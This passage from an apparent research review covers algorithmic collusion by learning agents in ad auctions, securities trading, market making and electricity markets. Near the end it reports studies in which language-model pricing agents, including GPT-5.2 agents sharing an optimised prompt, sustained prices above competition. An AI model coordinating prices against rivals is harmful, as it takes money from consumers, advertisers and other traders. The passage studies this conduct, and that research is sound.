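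The result assumes that agents use the information only to improve their estimates. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that agents with memory could also use the same information to detect and punish a rival that stops colluding.

In *Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation*, Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues gave Q-learning agents a memory and found that more information reduced the platform's revenue. They simulated a search auction with two ad positions, which attract five and two clicks. Three advertisers value a click at 3, 2 and 1, and each winner pays the next-highest bid below its own for each click. In the competitive benchmark, the middle advertiser bids 1.60 and the lowest bids 1.00, so the platform earns 5 × 1.60 + 2 × 1.00 = 10.

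In one version, the agents saw all the bids from the previous round, remembered them and calculated what other bids would have earned. In the other, each agent saw only its own reward. Hiding the bids raised the platform's revenue by 22 per cent in the main experiment. Bids tended to be below the benchmark, especially when agents had more data, because advertisers who won a position learned to bid less, which kept prices low.

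The two studies differ in the auction format, the advertisers' values and the agents' memory, so comparing them can't show which difference reverses the effect of feedback. Google reveals the minimum winning bid in display auctions but keeps search bids private, which matches the more profitable choice in each simulation but doesn't establish Google's motive. When Google cut back its report on search terms in 2020, it cited users' privacy, while industry specialists said that advertisers could no longer see at least 20 per cent of the terms.

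### Do other learners bid low too?

Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2023), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced the low bids and then changed the agents. With constant exploration, agents that started with Banchio and Skrzypacz's optimistic estimate of 100 for every bid kept returning to low bids, while those that started at zero reached the competitive equilibrium. Bids also came closer to equilibrium when the agents gave little weight to future profit.

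Pairing different learners had a similar effect. Two agents using Exp3, which chooses bids at random but gives more weight to those that have earned more, quickly reached equilibrium. A Q-learner paired with an Exp3 agent got there more slowly, and most other mixed pairs also reached equilibrium. The main exceptions involved UCB1, which favours bids it has seldom tried, and a simple rule that usually repeats the bid with the best average so far. Either could end up below equilibrium against some Q-learners, as could two UCB1 agents.

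Rawat's simulations vary many more conditions, including the number of bidders, their values and their budgets. When the bidders were Q-learners with constant values, first-price and second-price auctions earned almost the same revenue. One likely reason is that Rawat's Q-learners started with estimates at or near zero, the setting that led to competition in Bichler and colleagues' study. Second-price auctions earned more when the bidders were contextual bandits, which use information about each auction to choose a bid, while first-price auctions earned more when the bidders were agents that pace a limited budget. Revenue depended most on the number of bidders among the learning agents and on how tight budgets were among the pacing agents.

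These results weaken the claim that first-price auctions generally cause algorithms to collude. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations, bids were low only when both bidders used a particular kind of learning algorithm. The finding could still matter if rival advertisers buy the same software.

Bidders' objectives can also lower revenue in a first-price auction, even without collusion or bad learning. Bichler and colleagues studied bidders that maximise return on investment, meaning profit divided by the price paid. A value maximiser, by contrast, only has to keep its return above a limit. Suppose two return maximisers compete, their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the minimum price is 0.05. In equilibrium, each bids about 0.25 for an impression worth 1, while a profit maximiser facing another profit maximiser bids about 0.50. Winning at 0.25 gives a return of 300 per cent, compared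 with 100 per cent at 0.50. In a second-price auction, both kinds of bidder would bid their full value.

Some exchanges reported large revenue losses after they moved to first-price auctions. Return-seeking bidders could have caused such losses without colluding. Outsiders can't tell from the bids alone whether bidders colluded, because they don't know what the impressions were worth to the advertisers.

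### Bidding through the same agency

An advertising agency can coordinate its clients' bids without learning or retaliation. In the search auction above, suppose one agency represents the two advertisers that value a click at 3 and 2. The second client's bid of 1.60 sets the price the first client pays per click. The agency can lower that bid to 1.20, which is still above the outsider's bid of 1.00. Both clients keep their positions, but the first now pays 6 for its five clicks instead of 8, and the platform's revenue falls from 10 to 8.

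Field evidence for such an effect comes from a 2021 study by Decarolis and Rovigatti of nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions. They estimated that the average rise in concentration from mergers and takeovers among agencies had reduced Google's revenue by about 11 per cent. Agencies also pool data and automate bidding, which may save clients money without coordination, so the figure measures the effect of concentration and not collusion alone.

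*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Bidding and Collusion in Online Advertising* (Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues, 2024) simulates agencies that bid for several advertisers. Platform revenue was lower when some advertisers bid through a common agency than when all bid separately, and the difference was larger with neural networks than with Q-learning. A Q-learning agency has to try every combination of its clients' bids, which means 225 combinations for two clients with 15 possible bids each.

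Coordination works differently when the clients are value maximisers. In the earlier example, slots A and B are each worth 10 to a value maximiser. Suppose this bidder is an agency's client, another client of the agency bids 8 for slot A, and an outside advertiser still bids 14 for slot B. The first client can't afford both slots, so it bids 10 for each and wins only slot A.

If the agency lowers the other client's bid for slot A from 8 to 4, the first client can bid 15 for each slot and win both.

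| | Separate bids | Coordinated bids |
|---|---|---|
| Value the first client wins | 10 | 20 |
| Amount it pays | 8 | 18 |
| Its profit | 2 | 2 |
| Outside advertiser's profit | 4 | 0 |
| Platform's revenue | 18 | 18 |

The client has used the money it saved on slot A to outbid the outsider for slot B. In this example, the platform loses nothing and the clients' profits don't change, so an index based on profit would be zero even though the agency has coordinated their bids. A regulator that looked only for a fall in platform revenue would also miss the coordination.

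Rivals that share a bidding tool may also coordinate unintentionally. Banchio and Skrzypacz point out that algorithms from the same supplier process data in similar ways, which could help them settle on the same low bids. A platform that supplies autobidders has less reason than an agency to allow this, because the platform earns more when prices are high.

### How closely real autobidders resemble these learners

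Like the simulated agents, real autobidders compete in many auctions, adjust their bids after seeing results and usually know little about their rivals. Many autobidders also come from a few large suppliers, so rivals may be running nearly identical software.

However, the simulated markets are much more stable than real ones. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's main experiment, the same two bidders value every impression at 1 for a million auctions. If they met 10,000 times a day, this would take 100 days, and neither could change its goal or software in that time. Real impressions vary with the reader and the page, and the competing advertisers change too. When Bichler and colleagues drew new values for each auction, Exp3 agents still learned to bid at equilibrium, but only after millions of auctions.

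Bichler and colleagues argue that if collusion seldom appears in a stable simulation, it is even less likely in a changing market. This argument is reasonable for agents like theirs, which don't remember rivals' bids, but weaker for agents that do, because they could learn to retaliate.

Language models that plan campaigns might coordinate in a different way, by setting higher return targets for their autobidders. If two rivals' models both did this, both autobidders would bid less. In pricing experiments that Rawat reviews, language models reached prices above the competitive level on their own, and seemingly harmless changes to their prompts substantially changed the outcome.

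Most autobidders also differ from the Q-learners in having a budget to pace. An agent that has spent most of its budget by noon lowers its bids, whatever its rivals do. Rawat warns that the resulting low revenue can look like collusion but needs the opposite remedy. In those simulations, switching from first-price to second-price auctions in response would have reduced the platform's revenue further.

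## Collusion among trading algorithms

Advertisers' agents collude by keeping their bids low. Traders who know what a security is worth can collude by trading less than they would in competition, because each of their orders moves the price against all of them.

### Why informed traders gain from restraint

Suppose two trading firms learn that a share trading at $20.00 is worth $20.12. Their buying pushes the price up because sellers ask more for each extra share and market makers treat heavy buying as a sign of good news. Assume that the price rises by one cent for every 100 shares the firms buy in total, and that both firms pay the final price.

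| Shares bought by each firm | Final price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 400 and 400 | $20.08 | $16 and $16 |
| 300 and 300 | $20.06 | $18 and $18 |
| 450 and 300 | $20.075 | $20.25 and $13.50 |

If one firm buys 400 shares, the other does best by buying 400 too, and each earns $16, which is the competitive benchmark. In a cartel, each firm would buy 300 shares and make six cents on each instead of four, for a profit of $18. This restraint is hard to maintain, because a firm that secretly bought 450 would earn $2.25 more while its partner earned $4.50 less.

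Cheating is also hard to detect, because neither firm can see the other's orders and other traders' orders move the price too. If the price ends at $20.075 instead of $20.06, the partner may have cheated, or another trader may have bought 150 shares.

### Two speculators in a simulated market

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether Q-learning agents would learn this kind of restraint without instruction to cooperate. In their simulated market, a new short-lived security, such as an option about to expire, trades in each period. Two speculators know exactly what it will pay. Noise traders buy or sell for reasons unrelated to its value, such as a need for cash. A third group, the "information-insensitive" investors, ignores news and buys more whenever the price is below its usual level. This group is meant to represent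 small investors who trade on price charts and pension funds that hedge their risks. A market maker sees the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders, but not who sent them, and sets a price that limits its holdings and its pricing errors.

Q-learning agents played the two speculators. Each agent chose among 15 order sizes, from slightly less than a cartel would trade to slightly more than competitors would. It based its choice on the current security's value, the previous security's value and the previous price, so it kept a table of 46,500 estimates. The learning rate was 0.01 and the discount factor 0.95, and the agents experimented at random less often over time. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each market and stopped each simulation only when neither agent had changed its strategy for a million periods in a row. This took between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

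In the low-noise market, where noise traders' orders were roughly a thousandth the size of a speculator's, the agents earned about 10 per cent more than the competitive benchmark. They scored about 0.75 on the index used for ad auctions, where 0 is competition and 1 is a perfect cartel. In the share example, that score would mean each speculator buys 350 shares and earns $17.50. The gain is modest for such a high score because two competing speculators already earn most of what a cartel could. Even a perfect cartel would raise their profits by only 12.5 per cent.

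### Low noise: punishment triggered by prices

Economists worked out in the 1980s how firms that can't observe one another might still collude. In a price-trigger strategy, each firm holds back as long as prices stay close to what joint restraint would produce. If the price moves much further than that, all the firms go back to competing for a while. In the share example, a firm that cheats gains $2.25 once, then loses $2 in each punishment round, so two rounds are enough to make cheating unprofitable.

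The agents arrive at something very similar by trial and error. Early in training, both trade at random. Large orders do well against a random rival, so both agents learn to favour them whatever the last price was. As random trades become rarer, the agents send large orders against each other. Their profits fall to the competitive level, and so do their estimates of what large orders earn after a big price move.

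The agents then change how they trade after a modest price move. A large order at that point makes the next price move big, and each agent has learned that little profit follows a big move. Its estimated value for large orders after a modest move eventually falls below its estimated value for small ones. Both agents switch to small orders, which keeps price moves modest, and the higher profits reinforce the choice. After a big move, large orders still have the highest estimated value, so both agents send them. This works as a punishment, although neither agent models its rival or has any concept of cheating.

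Dou and colleagues checked this account by interfering with trained agents. When they forced one agent to trade more heavily for a single period, it made extra profit at the other's expense. In the next period, both traded heavily and both earned less than usual. The researchers also moved the price with an artificial order from the noise traders. The agents ignored an order worth 0.25 per cent of a speculator's usual trade but reacted about equally strongly to orders worth 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent, as they would if they reacted only when the price crossed a threshold. In the most convincing test, the researchers removed the previous price from what the agents could observe, and the index fell to zero.

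In discussion slides with the same title as the paper, Hao Yang called it "mysterious" that Q-learners, which can't reason about an opponent, match a theory about traders who do. The test without past prices partly explains this. An agent doesn't need to reason about its rival if the last price already reflects what the rival did and the agent can choose a different order for each price. Yang also asked whether agents that behave as the theory predicts have truly "learned" its principles. The answer matters little to other investors, who face the same prices either way.

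### High noise: large orders abandoned after bad luck

Price triggers stop working when noise traders move the price so much that speculators can no longer infer each other's trades from it. Dou and colleagues found that speculators' profits were high under these conditions too. The noise traders' orders in their high-noise market were about as large as a speculator's own, and a thousand times larger than in their low-noise market.

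Suppose that in the share example, noise traders are equally likely to move the price up or down by 10 cents, and the rival firm buys 300 shares.

| Order | Noise traders buy | Noise traders sell | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 shares | −$12 | +$48 | $18 |
| 400 shares | −$20 | +$60 | $20 |

An order for 400 shares might earn more on average than an order for 300 but do worse when luck is bad. If an agent tries 400 and has a run of bad luck, its estimate of the profit from 400 drops and it goes back to 300. It then seldom tries 400 again, so the estimate stays too low. After a run of good luck, the agent keeps buying 400, and later results bring the estimate back down to its true level. Over many periods the agent gives up large orders without having tested them fairly, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. If two agents both do this, they trade less and earn more than they would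 in competition.

When the researchers forced one agent in the high-noise market to trade more heavily for a period, it made extra profit and then immediately returned to its usual orders, while the other agent didn't react. The first agent could have kept trading heavily without punishment, but it had never learned that doing so was profitable. Raising the discount factor from 0.05 to 0.95, which makes agents more patient, increased collusion in the low-noise market, where agents give up profit now to avoid punishment later. It made almost no difference in the high-noise market, where the learning rate mattered instead. With a rate of 0.001, a single bad result hardly moves an estimate, and the collusion index fell to about 0.1.

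Collusion weakens between these extremes. The index was lowest when noise orders were roughly 3 to 20 per cent of a speculator's usual order. At that level, the noise hides cheating but isn't strong enough to deter the agents from placing large orders. Goldstein says collusion occurs at low and high noise "but not in the middle", although the paper reports that profits stayed above the competitive benchmark throughout.

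The price-trigger mechanism also needs many information-insensitive investors. Without them, the market maker sets prices almost entirely by guessing what the speculators know. The speculators then have to keep their orders small enough to hide among those of the noise traders, so it is hard to infer from the price what they did. In such a market, the algorithms collude only through over-pruning.

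### Whether this is collusion

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) rejects the word "collusion". He argues that to collude is to have a secret agreement, usually with a suggestion of wrongdoing, yet the Wharton paper's abstract denies any "agreement, communication, or intent". Cautious trading alone does not prove collusion, because even a lone trader with private information limits its orders to avoid moving the price.

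Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour. Traders must earn more than the competitive benchmark, and each must be able to gain temporarily at the others' expense by deviating from the shared behaviour. Only restraint beyond ordinary caution counts as collusion, because the benchmark already allows for traders considering their own effect on the price, as a firm that buys 400 shares in the example does.

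This definition meets Brown's objection better for price triggers than for over-pruning. Agents that return to competition after a suspicious price behave much like members of a cartel. Agents that over-prune have wrongly given up large orders, a mistake that happens to benefit both of them. Dou and colleagues concede that this mistake may not count as collusion in the terminology of Calvano and colleagues, who would call it "spurious". But Brown's objection is about the name, and other traders get worse prices under either mechanism.

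### Who pays, and what happens to prices

In the low-noise market, each agent earned an average of about 54 units per period. The information-insensitive investors lost about 108, while the noise traders and the market maker roughly broke even. Most of that loss would have occurred without collusion, because two competing speculators would have taken about 98. In the high-noise market, the information-insensitive investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20.

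Collusion also makes prices less accurate. In the share example, competition moves the price to $20.08, four cents short of the true value, while a cartel leaves it six cents short. Dou and colleagues measure how informative prices are by comparing the variance of the speculators' orders with that of the noise traders'. By that measure, prices become 44 per cent less informative when each speculator cuts its order from 400 to 300 shares. Liquidity also falls, in the sense that the market maker must take on a larger position when noise traders send an order. These effects grow with the agents' excess profits under both mechanisms.

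### Market makers that stop undercutting too soon

Speculators trade at prices that others set. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, published in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2026, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) had Q-learning agents set these prices.

Two market-making bots each quote a price for one share, and a client buys from the cheaper one or not at all. If the quotes are equal, the bots split the sale. The share is worth either 0 or 4, with equal probability. The client has some idea of which it is, and has private reasons to want the share more or less. Clients are more likely to buy when the share is worth 4, so a bot that charged the average value of 2 would lose money. Competition should push the price to 2.68, where market makers break even.

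After a million clients, the bots' average price was 4.97, 1.85 times the competitive price. They had learned to protect themselves against better-informed clients but not to undercut each other. When both charge 5.00, each earns an average of 0.30 per client. A bot that charged 4.90 instead would win every sale and earn an average of 0.59.

The bots fail to learn this because individual results vary so much. At 4.90, about seven clients in ten buy nothing. A sale earns 0.90 if the share is worth 4, and 4.90 if it is worthless. A bot tries each price at random only about 90 times during training. Even if its rival charged 5.00 every time, an average of 90 results would typically be off by about 0.18, which is large compared with the 0.29 the bot stands to gain. Early in training, when prices are high, undercutting is so profitable that the bots learn to do it anyway. As prices fall, the gain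 shrinks, and eventually the bots no longer experiment enough to detect it.

These bots remember past prices only through their estimates, so they can't punish each other, and Colliard and colleagues rule out tacit collusion as the explanation. The cause is closer to over-pruning, which also gets worse with noise. When clients' private reasons for buying vary more, a purchase is weaker evidence of what the share is worth, so theory predicts a lower price, but the bots' prices rose.

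Adding more bots brings prices closer to the competitive level. When two bots charge the same price, one can double its sales by undercutting the other. With five bots, undercutting multiplies its sales by five, a gain that is much easier for the bot to detect. In the standard theory, adding a third market maker has no effect on prices because two are enough for full competition.

A smaller tick can widen spreads, the opposite of what regulators want. It makes undercutting more profitable, since a bot can win the whole sale with a smaller price cut. But it also gives the bots more prices to learn about. Halving the tick in this market from 0.10 to 0.05 would raise the number of possible prices from 139 to 277, and each would get about 45 random trials instead of 90. In the simulations, once the tick was small enough, the reduction in trials per price outweighed the larger reward for undercutting,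 and spreads widened.

HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026), a summary of the study from the researchers' business school, connects this to the half-cent tick that US regulators have adopted for some shares. The warning is worth testing, but the simulation can't be used to predict the effect of a half-cent tick, because its tick of 0.10 is 5 per cent of the share's average value, while one cent is 0.05 per cent of a $20 share.

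### Other algorithms and new entrants

Real trading firms can choose other algorithms, and new firms can enter. Dou and colleagues tested up to nine speculators. With low noise, the collusion index fell as the number rose beyond four. With high noise, the evidence is unclear. Their March 2025 draft reports that the index rose with more speculators, but the draft's theory and the July version of the paper suggest that it falls.

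A better learner could also exploit the other agents. In the high-noise market, an agent with a low learning rate did very well against one with a high rate, sometimes earning more than a cartel member would. Collusion through over-pruning therefore looks vulnerable to any firm that tests large orders properly. Price triggers held up better than over-pruning when the agents had different learning rates.

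Liyan Yang (2025), in *Discussion on “Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets”*, made a similar point about the market-making bots. A person who understood the simulated market would always beat them, so it is hard to see why anyone would use them there. Owners might use learning algorithms in real markets because those markets are too complex for anyone to understand fully, but then they do not face the study's comparison between people and bots. Yang added that Q-learning can be sensitive to its starting estimates and the list of available prices, and that it can get stuck on a choice that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

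Both research teams considered whether owners would install algorithms that learn better. Colliard and colleagues let the market makers choose how much their bots experiment. None wanted more experimentation than in the main simulations, because when one bot learns to undercut, its rival soon does too, and both earn less. Dou and colleagues let the agents adjust their own learning rates and found that they could settle together on high rates, at which they learn less accurately but keep profits up. Dou and colleagues add that many firms may buy similar systems from the same suppliers. These arguments apply only to firms already sharing the profits, since a newcomer has no such profits to protect.

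### From simulations to real markets

Algorithms respond to their surroundings, even if Goldstein is right that they, unlike people, behave no differently in a laboratory. In Dou and colleagues' own simulations, the same learning rule produced results close to those of a cartel or close to those of competition, depending on the amount of noise and whether the rule could see the last price. Applying the results to a real market requires knowing which algorithms firms use there, with what settings, and how noisy the prices are.

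Training time is another difference. At one period per second around the clock, 20 million periods would take about 230 days, and 50 billion would take almost 1,600 years. A firm could train its agents faster in its own simulation, but they would learn to trade against simulated rivals. Hao Yang doubted that firms train for so long, or that market conditions stay the same during that time.

Shorter training could make trading algorithms more or less competitive, depending on why their prices are high. Agents develop price triggers only after a long competitive phase, so stopping training early could prevent this kind of collusion. But market-making bots set high prices when they have experimented too little. HEC Paris suggests that these bots might need billions of trades to become more competitive, and that markets change too quickly to provide that many.

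None of these studies has market data showing learning algorithms colluding in securities trading. Dou and colleagues report that Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, said machines in high-frequency trading already showed cooperative behaviour without human input, but his remark is not market data. They also cite evidence of collusion in financial markets, including 1994 studies of human dealers on Nasdaq. The closest evidence about algorithms comes from a study by Assad and colleagues, which linked pricing software at German petrol stations to higher prices.

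Some market data fit the simulations. Colliard and colleagues point to a 2019 study by Brogaard and Garriott, which found that trading in Canadian shares kept getting cheaper as more high-frequency market makers entered, even when there were already well over two. Learning algorithms would produce this pattern, but differences in speed or cost between firms might also produce it.

A more specific sign would be the way quotes respond to risk. When Colliard and colleagues made the simulated share riskier after training, the bots' profits fell and they soon raised their prices. When the researchers made it less risky, the bots earned more at their existing price, so they did not cut it. Researchers could look for the same asymmetry in real quotes without knowing which firms use which software. Finding it wouldn't be proof, because prices also rise quickly and fall slowly in some ordinary product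 markets.

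## Whether selection keeps or removes collusive agents

In the auction simulations of Banchio and Skrzypacz and the trading simulations of Dou and colleagues, the same agents learned alongside each other throughout, whereas real owners replace agents. If owners copy whichever agent earns most, collusive agents might spread because collusion is profitable, or disappear because an agent that cheats its partners earns more than they do.

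### How copying the winner ends collusion

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each has an agent that decides how many units to make. A unit costs $10 to make and sells for 100 − Q dollars, where Q is the two firms' total output. If each firm makes 30 units, the price is $40 and each earns $30 per unit, or $900 in total. Neither could earn more by changing only its own output, so this is the competitive benchmark. In a cartel, each would make 22.5 units and earn $1,012.50.

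Now one agent raises its output from 30 to 35. The price falls to $35, so the agent earns 35 × 25 = $875 and its rival earns 30 × 25 = $750. The agent's owner makes $25 less than before, but anyone who ranks the two agents by profit will put this one first. If the rival's owner copies it, both firms make 35 units and earn $700 each.

*Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (Schaffer, 1989) challenges Friedman's claim that survival favours firms that maximise profit. When firms are large enough to affect prices, a firm that gives up some profit reduces its own chance of survival but may reduce its competitors' chances more, which Schaffer calls "spiteful" behaviour.

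The copying continues past 35 units. Both firms earn the same margin on each unit, so the one that produces more earns more profit as long as the price is above cost.

| Units made | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5 and 22.5 | $55 | $1,012.50 each |
| 30 and 22.5 | $47.50 | $1,125 and $843.75 |
| 30 and 30 | $40 | $900 each |
| 35 and 30 | $35 | $875 and $750 |
| 45 and 45 | $10 | $0 each |
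| 50 and 45 | $5 | −$250 and −$225 |
| 40 and 45 | $15 | $200 and $225 |

Owners who copy the leader therefore keep raising output until each firm makes 45 units and neither makes a profit. After that, an agent that makes any other amount does worse than its rival, so nobody copies it.

*The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1997) proved a general version of this result. If firms copy the most profitable output and occasionally experiment, they all end up producing the quantity they would choose if they took the market price as given. This is more competitive than the benchmark used to measure collusion. Two firms making 45 units each would score −8 on the collusion index. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2004) extended the result to other games, including price competition between makers of complementary products.

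The same reasoning applies to the two trading firms that know a $20.00 share is worth $20.12. If each buys 400 shares, each earns $16. If one buys 500 instead, it earns $15 and its rival earns $12. Owners who copied whichever firm earned more would keep increasing their purchases until each firm bought 600 shares and the price reached $20.12. But they would need to know what the rival bought and earned, and trading firms seldom do.

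### Agents that retaliate

Owners in Vega-Redondo's model copy a quantity after comparing profits from one round. The result can change if they copy whole strategies and compare profits over many rounds.

Suppose a "steady" agent always makes 30 units. A "retaliator" starts at 22.5 and stays there, but makes 30 in any round after its rival has made more than 22.5. Over ten rounds they earn:

| Pair | Profit over ten rounds |
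|---|---|
| Two retaliators | $10,125 each |
| A steady agent and a retaliator | $9,225 and $8,943.75 |
| Two steady agents | $9,000 each |

An owner who looked only at the mixed pair would copy the steady agent, but one who compared many separate markets would see that pairs of retaliators earned the highest profits. A retaliator earns $900 more than a steady agent would when its rival is a retaliator, and $56.25 less when its rival is a steady agent. If pairs form at random and owners copy the type with the higher average profit, retaliators spread once they make up more than 56.25 / 956.25, or about 6 per cent, of all agents. Selection might therefore fail to start collusion but keep it going once enough agents are willing to collude.

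The length of the record that owners compare also matters. In *Evolving Rules*, Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang (2025) let firms choose between copying the most profitable firm and making the best reply to what rivals did last round. They show that best reply can take over, even though imitators earn more when both kinds of firm keep their rules forever.

Suppose two firms have imitated each other for 100 rounds, each producing 45 units and earning zero profit. One then switches to best reply, cuts its output to 22.5 units and earns $506.25. The imitator earns twice as much in that round, $1,012.50, but its average over all 101 rounds is about $10. An owner who compares average profits under each rule will therefore switch to best reply. If both firms use best reply, they settle at 30 units each.

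Ding and colleagues find that when there are more than two firms, imitators can also settle on other quantities, possibly including the cartel's. This happens only if mistakes in choosing rules are as common as mistakes in choosing quantities.

The closest selection experiment on language models tested cooperation rather than pricing. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a repeated game of giving to one another. The top-earning half survived each generation, and new agents wrote their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Under this rule, cooperation rose over ten generations among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that these changes came from how the models tend to write strategies rather than from selection.

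### Retaliation learned by trial and error

Agents can learn to retaliate without being programmed to. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two Q-learning agents set prices for competing products. Each agent could choose among 15 prices and remembered both prices from the previous round. The cheaper product attracted more customers, but not all of them. In the main simulations, the agents scored 0.85 on the collusion index.

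When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price for a round, the other cut its own price in the next. Both usually returned to high prices within five to seven rounds. More than 95 per cent of the forced cuts were unprofitable once the effect of this retaliation was included. Agents that had no memory, or gave little weight to future profits, priced much more competitively.

Calvano and colleagues also calculated how much each trained agent could have gained by switching to the best possible reply to its partner's strategy. The average gain was about 0.2 per cent of the agent's profit. An owner who replaced one of these agents with a cleverer one would therefore gain almost nothing, unless the partner kept learning and the new agent could exploit that.

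Owners can more easily profit from replacing agents that set high prices because they have learned badly. Calvano and colleagues expect owners to dismiss algorithms that "grossly fail to optimize". Owners would therefore have reason to dismiss the over-pruning traders in Dou and colleagues' high-noise market, but not agents whose partners punish them for trading more.

Copying a successful colluder is less reliable than keeping it. When Calvano and colleagues re-paired trained agents with partners from other simulations, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, because each original pair had learned its own way to coordinate. Lewontin's condition of heredity therefore holds only weakly here, because a copy has the same program but loses most of the original's success with an unfamiliar partner. The new pairs recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, though to a somewhat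 lower level. An owner who judged a copy by its first few results might discard it just before it became profitable.

### Learners that cannot collude

Some learning methods can't sustain collusion even when it would be profitable. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, define these methods by how they treat **δ-empirically dominated** actions. An action is dominated in this sense if some other single action would have earned strictly more in all but a fraction δ of the rounds so far. With δ = 0.01, a price is dominated if one particular alternative would have earned more in at least 99 per cent of those rounds.

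A learner is **domination-avoiding** if it eventually almost stops choosing dominated actions. More exactly, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, in any long enough run and against any opponents, the learner is expected to choose δ-dominated actions in at most a fraction ε of rounds.

Nisan and Zerah apply this definition to the kind of pricing game that Calvano and colleagues used. In a simple version, two sellers have no costs and every customer buys from one of them. A seller's share of customers is 1 / (1 + e^(own price − rival's price)), so sellers who charge the same price split the market equally. Each seller earns 1 when both charge the competitive price of 2, and 2 when both charge 4.

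Suppose the allowed prices are 2, 2.50, 3, 3.50 and 4. The table compares the two highest.

| Rival's price | Profit from charging 4 | Profit from charging 3.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| 3.50 | 1.51 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 1.32 |
| 2.50 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Charging 3.50 earns more than charging 4 whatever the rival charges, so a learner that avoids dominated prices gives up 4. Once both sellers have given up 4, charging 3 always earns more than charging 3.50, and once they have given up 3.50, charging 2.50 always earns more than charging 3. The process stops at 2.50 because a seller whose rival charges 2.50 earns slightly more by matching it than by charging 2.

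The theorem generalises this result. If two domination-avoiding learners play the pricing game with any finite list of prices that spans the competitive price, the fraction of rounds in which they charge prices close to it approaches 1. "Close" means within twice the largest gap between neighbouring prices, which in this example means from 1 to 3.

Exp3, the method that reached equilibrium in Bichler and colleagues' auctions, is domination-avoiding if it restarts over ever longer periods. Fictitious play, which always makes the best reply to the rival's past record, is also domination-avoiding. A weaker and very common standard is no external regret, which requires a learner to do as well on average, in the long run, as the best single action would have done. Nisan and Zerah prove that learners can meet this standard and still keep prices arbitrarily high.

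Memory alone doesn't exempt a learner from the theorem. A seller could run a separate domination-avoiding learner for each possible set of last-round prices, and the combination would still avoid dominated actions. Q-learning is exempt because it also counts future profit. Suppose both sellers charge 4, and any price cut leads to one round in which both charge 2. A cut to 3.50 earns an extra 0.18 now and costs 1 in the next round. A patient Q-learner includes that loss in its estimate for 3.50 and keeps charging 4, a price that a domination-avoiding learner would have to abandon. Nisan and Zerah compare this to the "Marshmallow test", in which children get a larger treat if they wait.

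Owners can be short-sighted in the same way as these learners. If they copy whichever price earned most each day, they will abandon high prices. If they judge whole agents over a quarter, an agent that undercuts its rival is also judged on the profit it loses when the rival later punishes it. Collusive agents are therefore more likely to survive when owners evaluate them over longer periods, just as a single learner is more likely to keep prices high when it is patient.

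The theorem doesn't show that owners would choose domination-avoiding agents, and owners who compared profits across many markets might well prefer agents that look ahead. In the example, two domination-avoiding agents earn between 1 and 1.25 each, while two that look ahead could earn 2.

### One set of instructions for both rivals

A supplier that serves both firms has a different reason to reject spite, which can lower their combined profit. In the opening example, that profit falls from $1,800 to $1,625 when one firm raises its output from 30 to 35. Either owner might copy the change, but a supplier that wanted both customers to do well would not.

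Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, tested a similar arrangement. Two agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 set prices in simulated markets, each instructed to maximise its own user's profits. They also shared a prompt, which a language model revised after reading both agents' records from four 30-round markets. Tian told this model to improve total profit through general advice and barred it from naming particular prices or using the prompt to share secrets.

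The agents already charged more than the competitive price before the first prompt revision. After three revisions, prices were steadier and each agent's profit was closer to what it would earn under a monopoly (p = 0.03). The pattern also held in four new markets. The revised prompts included advice to keep a stable discount or premium relative to the rival, to avoid ties, and, in the second version, to raise prices when competitors' prices drifted upward. They never included an instruction to agree on prices.

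Total profit did not change significantly, so the revisions seem to have made collusion steadier and more evenly shared without making it more profitable. Each new prompt replaced the last one regardless of which had earned more, so Tian studied revision without selection. An owner who selected prompts by total profit would have had little reason to prefer the final version, unless the owner also valued steadier profits.

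### Replacing the agents in an electricity market

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, examined what happens when short-sighted bidders replace trained ones. They used deep reinforcement learning to train bidding agents for four simulated power generators in 18 versions of the market. They then selected three versions in which prices looked suspiciously high and the agents had tempting opportunities to deviate.

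The best-response test started from the trained agents' bids. The researchers then repeatedly had each generator in turn switch to the bid that would give it the highest immediate profit, given the others' latest bids. In the two low-demand markets, the first generators to switch earned more, but as the others responded, profits generally fell below what the trained agents had earned.

An owner who briefly tried such a replacement would therefore have kept it. If every owner had done the same, all or most would have been worse off. In these two markets, the trained agents also punished a generator that broke the pattern, which supports the view that they were colluding.

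The third market had high prices but showed neither effect. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute those prices mainly to limits on the transmission lines, which can leave customers dependent on particular generators. In the low-demand markets, the punishments disappeared when the researchers retrained the agents with very little memory or concern for future profit, but bids did not consistently fall. Selection against collusive agents might therefore do little to lower prices in markets like these.

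### Pricing software at German petrol stations

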